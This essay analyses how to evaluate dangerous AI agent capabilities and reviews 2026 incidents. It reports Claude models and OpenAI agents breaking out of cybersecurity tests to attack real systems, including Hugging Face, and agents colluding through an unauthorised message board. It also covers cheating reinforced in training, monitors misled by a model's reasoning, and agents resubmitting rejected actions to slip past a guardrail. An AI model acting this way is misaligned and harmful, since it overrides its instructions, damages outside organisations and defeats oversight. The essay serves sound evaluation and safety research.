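Suppose a harmful task has three parts, which need reasoning, tool use and prediction, and an agent succeeds at them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. If success on each part is independent, the agent completes the task with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.16. If someone then gives it a simulator that raises the last probability to 0.9, its chance of completing the task rises to 0.9³, or about 0.73, with no change to its weights.

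The success rate jumps whether or not the parts fail independently. The task needs all three parts, so the agent can't succeed more often than its least reliable part, which limits it to at most 20% without the simulator. With the simulator, each part fails in 10% of attempts, so at least one part fails in at most 30%, and the agent succeeds at least 70% of the time.

Improving the parts that are already strong barely changes the success rate. Perfect reasoning would raise the original 0.16 only to 0.18. A laboratory could spend a year improving a model's reasoning and see almost no change on the harmful task, then see the success rate more than quadruple when a customer connects a simulator.

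The argument also assumes that the agent needs all three skills. Poor foresight is a weak safeguard against any harm that an agent can cause through trial and error.

Repeated attempts weaken the argument further. An agent that succeeds 16% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. When one success is enough to cause harm, evaluators therefore need to measure the chance of at least one success rather than pass^k, which is the chance that every attempt succeeds.

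### Three kinds of measurement

An evaluator who wants to rely on an agent being unable to do a task should measure each skill separately, because otherwise nobody knows which one limits the agent. The evaluator also has to test the whole task, because the effect of a weak skill depends on how the task combines them. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 imply a success rate of at most 0.2 if the task needs every skill, but at least 0.9 if any one of them is enough.

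The remaining measurement is the effect of better tools. An evaluator can replace one part of the agent's work at a time with something close to perfect, such as a worked-out plan, ready-made tool calls or an exact simulator. In the example, the results would be:

| Part made perfect | Chance of success |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.16 |
| Reasoning | 0.18 |
| Tool use | 0.18 |
| Prediction | 0.81 |

The last row shows how much of the agent's safety depends on poor prediction. If a success rate of 0.5 would be unacceptable, the safety argument fails once prediction reaches 0.5/0.81, or about 0.62, so the evaluator might set an alarm at 0.4.

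An agent's poor performance with a better tool is weak evidence of safety unless the agent has practised with that tool. Most of the agents that Qian and colleagues tested did worse with an exact simulator, but Han and Qian's phone agent improved considerably after training with one. The harness also affects performance, as GPT-6 Astra's two sets of scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A claim that a system can't do something should therefore state which tools, harness and number of attempts it covers, and the developer should retest the system when any of these change.

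### Evaluation practice in 2026

Developers' cybersecurity evaluations mostly test reasoning, tool use and world modelling in combination. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model has to retrieve hidden information from another machine. The company turns off its product safeguards to find out what the underlying model can do. This makes sense when arguing that a model lacks an ability, since a blocked request could otherwise look like a missing skill. But a success rate on the whole exercise doesn't show how a better tool would change the result.

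A benchmark score can also miss the most dangerous thing an agent does. In July 2026, OpenAI ran its agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of these tasks. Those failures were poor evidence of what the models couldn't do, because agents stuck on such tasks broke out of their test environment, and hundreds of them went on to attack Hugging Face's real systems. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198. The attack didn't improve their scores, so a table of results would not have revealed it.

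The agents were supposed to work alone, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators believe the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone.

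A small calculation shows how sharing can do this. Suppose a task has three stages, and each agent has a 1% chance of solving any given stage. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one gets through all three is about 0.07%. If they share every solution, so that only one agent has to solve each stage, the chance is 99.7%. Copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places, so the real advantage would be smaller. Still, a test of one isolated agent is weak evidence of what many connected agents can do.

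Outside reviewers have had uneven access to the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. One of these reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it made no redactions. A reviewer who has only the internal report can check whether an inability argument is coherent but can't rerun the tests with a better tool.

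The other review drew on extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning threshold should be crossed before the risk becomes high. By then, Anthropic had also given six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Such access is much closer to what an evaluator needs to check claims that a model lacks a skill.

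### Reading an agent's world model

If an agent has the skills to cause harm, its developers need some other reason to trust it, such as being able to predict what it will do. Richens and colleagues point out that many safety proposals require an accurate model of how an agent affects its environment, but AI systems may learn to act well in environments that people can't model. Their theorem suggests that developers could get this model from the agent itself.

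For the booking agent, a researcher could extract the probability that a second press of "Pay" causes a second charge. The agent's policy gives its next action, and the extracted model gives the likely next state. The researcher can alternate the two to simulate a whole booking and notice the double charge before anyone loses money. The method needs only the agent's choices, so it would work for an outside evaluator who can't see the weights. The guarantee also becomes stronger as agents get better at long tasks, which is when safety matters more.

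A researcher can't always tell whether a recovered model describes the true environment or the agent's beliefs about it. The theorem concerns the true environment. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant for an agent that acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs, and there the same algorithm recovers those beliefs. If the agent wrongly thinks the travel site is a practice copy, a model of its beliefs will contain no real charge. That model could explain the agent's behaviour, but a researcher who mistook it for a model of the real site would overlook the harm.

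An uncooperative agent creates a harder problem, because the extraction algorithm assumes that the agent tries to achieve the goals it is given. If the fare page shows a discount 20% of the time but the agent bets as if the figure were 60%, the researcher will record a probability of 0.6. The theorem still holds, because an agent that bets this badly has a high failure rate and falls outside the theorem's conditions. But the researcher may be unable to measure that failure rate without already knowing the true probability.

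The error bound is also of little use for rare events, which include many serious accidents. The experiments so far used an environment with only 20 states, and Richens and colleagues leave scalable extraction to future work. For now, reading a frontier agent's world model this way is a research proposal, and I wouldn't count it as a safeguard.

### Keeping prediction separate from action

Other designs are meant to avoid the need to trust an agent at all. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would make predictions without having goals or being trained to bring about any outcome. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

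Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for ordinary agents. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the software blocks it if the estimate exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1%, the software would block a payment with an estimated 3% chance of charging the wrong customer.

Guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, aims for something closer to a proof. It uses a world model, a specification that says which effects of the system's actions are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the booking agent, the specification might say that the agent may not charge for any trip twice. The verifier would have to show that the agent can't cause a double charge, or that the probability of one is below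 some limit.

Such a guarantee holds only to the extent that the world model is accurate. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a double charge is at most 0.1% per booking, but at each step the model's probability for any set of outcomes may be wrong by up to 0.1 percentage points. Over a booking with 20 steps, these errors can add up to two percentage points, so the true chance could be as high as 2.1%. In that case, most of the risk would come from the model's errors, which the proof can't detect. Extracting a better model from the agent might help, but that model would come from the system the verifier is supposed to check.

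This makes the approach most promising where people can describe the environment well. It seems feasible for a payment system with a few hundred documented states, but is much harder for the open internet, where people react to what the agent does.

### How a predictor becomes an agent

The main objection to Scientist AI is that a predictor with no goal of its own can become part of an agent as soon as someone adds a goal and some tools. A short program could list the possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve the goal, carry out the one most likely to succeed, and repeat. If the goal is to get a ticket, and the predictor gives "Pay" a 90% chance of producing one and "Back" a 1% chance, the program presses "Pay".

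Developers built current agents in a similar way, by adding RL and tools to models trained to predict text. They also have a commercial reason to do this, since many customers would prefer a system that books a trip to one that predicts what booking it would involve.

Supporters can reply that training still gives the predictor no incentive to deceive anyone, because it rewards accurate probabilities whether or not people like the answers. A goal in a separate program is also easier to inspect and limit than one that RL has spread through billions of weights. A developer can also refuse to connect the predictor to tools, although someone who stole or copied it could connect it themselves.

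Predictions can influence the outcomes they describe. If a system forecasts that a flight will sell out, travellers may rush to buy tickets and make the forecast come true. A system rewarded for such forecasts might learn to choose ones that make themselves come true. Developers can reduce this risk by training only on events that have already happened, or by asking the system to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

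A goal-free guardrail also has to screen actions from agents that have goals. Suppose it misses 5% of harmful actions, and an agent can keep submitting different versions of a rejected action. If the misses are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 harmful versions gets through. The guardrail would have to treat repeated rejections as a reason to stop the agent, instead of judging each version separately.

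I find the replies fairly convincing about the predictor but much less so about the people who deploy it. The evidence on separate world models shows that attaching a predictor doesn't automatically produce a competent agent. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, two earlier designs usually made agents worse. But the training results suggest that this obstacle is temporary, so developers have to maintain the separation in a way that others can verify.

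### Did the models know where they were?

Cases from 2026 show why it matters whether an agent has misjudged its situation or is disregarding what it knows. In addition to the OpenAI incident, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during four sets of cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

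Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was that the models had mostly acted on the false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. The company therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Fortune (2026) similarly suggested that the models in the OpenAI case may not have regarded their actions as cheating. If these accounts were right, clearer instructions and properly isolated tests would solve much of the problem.

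In September, Anthropic published a much more detailed assessment and withdrew its earlier diagnosis, which it said had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

The models didn't all fail in the same way:

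| System | Its view of the situation | Its response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the task | Attacked much less often in reruns with clues that it had no authorisation |
| Internal Anthropic model | Thought it was using a replica of the internet, then realised its target was real | Stopped, but continued in most reruns |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept describing real systems as simulated | Continued in reruns with stronger evidence and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
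| OpenAI's agents | Often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task | Rarely changed course because of ethical doubts |

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then gained access to a security company's database. Early in the run, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It therefore predicted roughly correctly what the action would do in the real world, but it misjudged the present state, concluding that the world it was acting in wasn't real.

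Mythos 5 could have identified the system as real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same tool results without the preceding conversation, they were much more likely to do so. The failure therefore doesn't look like a simple lack of skill at reading the evidence.

The reruns are the best evidence on whether the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation affected its actions. Researchers restarted the model partway through and edited what it could see. Making the environment look more real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but had no meaningful effect on what it did. If the belief had been causing its actions, weakening it should have changed them. This is the test for whether an agent uses its world model, applied to its beliefs about its current situation.

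We still can't say that Mythos 5 knew it was on the real internet. It stopped when the evidence became unambiguous, and Anthropic's analysis of its internal activations gives only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state. The model seems to have avoided finding out, so asking whether it knew or misjudged may be too simple.

The evidence of awareness is clearer for OpenAI's agents. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often said they were doing something unintended, and found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. They ran this check on only 10 to 30 transcripts. A broader search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did. Restraint was possible, since one agent refused to take part in the attack and another abandoned a plan to email a researcher after a fellow agent objected.

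These agents were badly wrong about the scoring program. Many already had an answer that would have earned full marks, but they believed the program would check how they had obtained it, which it did not. Nearly all of the 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour seemed to be seeking information about the scorer, according to a classification that the investigators didn't have time to check in detail. A correct prediction might have prevented the attack, but it would not have made the agents honest, because they would then have submitted an answer they had obtained by cheating.

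### Different failures, different remedies

If an agent misjudges what it may attack, developers can give it better information. None of the four Claude prompts specified which systems were in scope, and Opus 4.7's reruns suggest that clear limits would have helped. Proper isolation would also have prevented these incidents, but it can't be a complete answer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions.

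If an agent knows that an action is out of bounds, more information won't be enough, and its training has to change. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and that training then reinforced them. It also identified the lack of a safe way to give up on difficult tasks as a cause. Similarly, RL on solvable problems made a small model more likely to invent missing tools. Rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible seems a sensible remedy in both cases. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to find a way to abort its task.

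Anthropic found no single part of its training that caused biased reasoning. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced the problem on a held-out test, and the company's newer models show less of it.

Monitoring also has to account for biased reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning misled them into treating it as if nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught these behaviours. A guardrail like Scientist AI would face the same difficulty if it relied on the agent's description of the present state. If the agent described a real system as a simulation, the guardrail could correctly predict the effects of every action in that simulation and still approve a real attack.

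Pre-release tests gave no warning of misconduct this serious. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems, about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test with 1,000 ordinary runs would miss the behaviour 96% of the time. But in a simulated reconstruction of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Evaluators would therefore learn more by varying the circumstances, for example by removing every legitimate solution, than by repeating familiar tests.

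Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did the same in roughly 30% of runs. They acted only after stating that their environment was simulated, and this time they were correct, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet. A test can partly avoid this ambiguity by stating exactly which systems the agent may touch. If the agent then attacks a forbidden system, it has broken its instructions, whether or not it believes the system is real.
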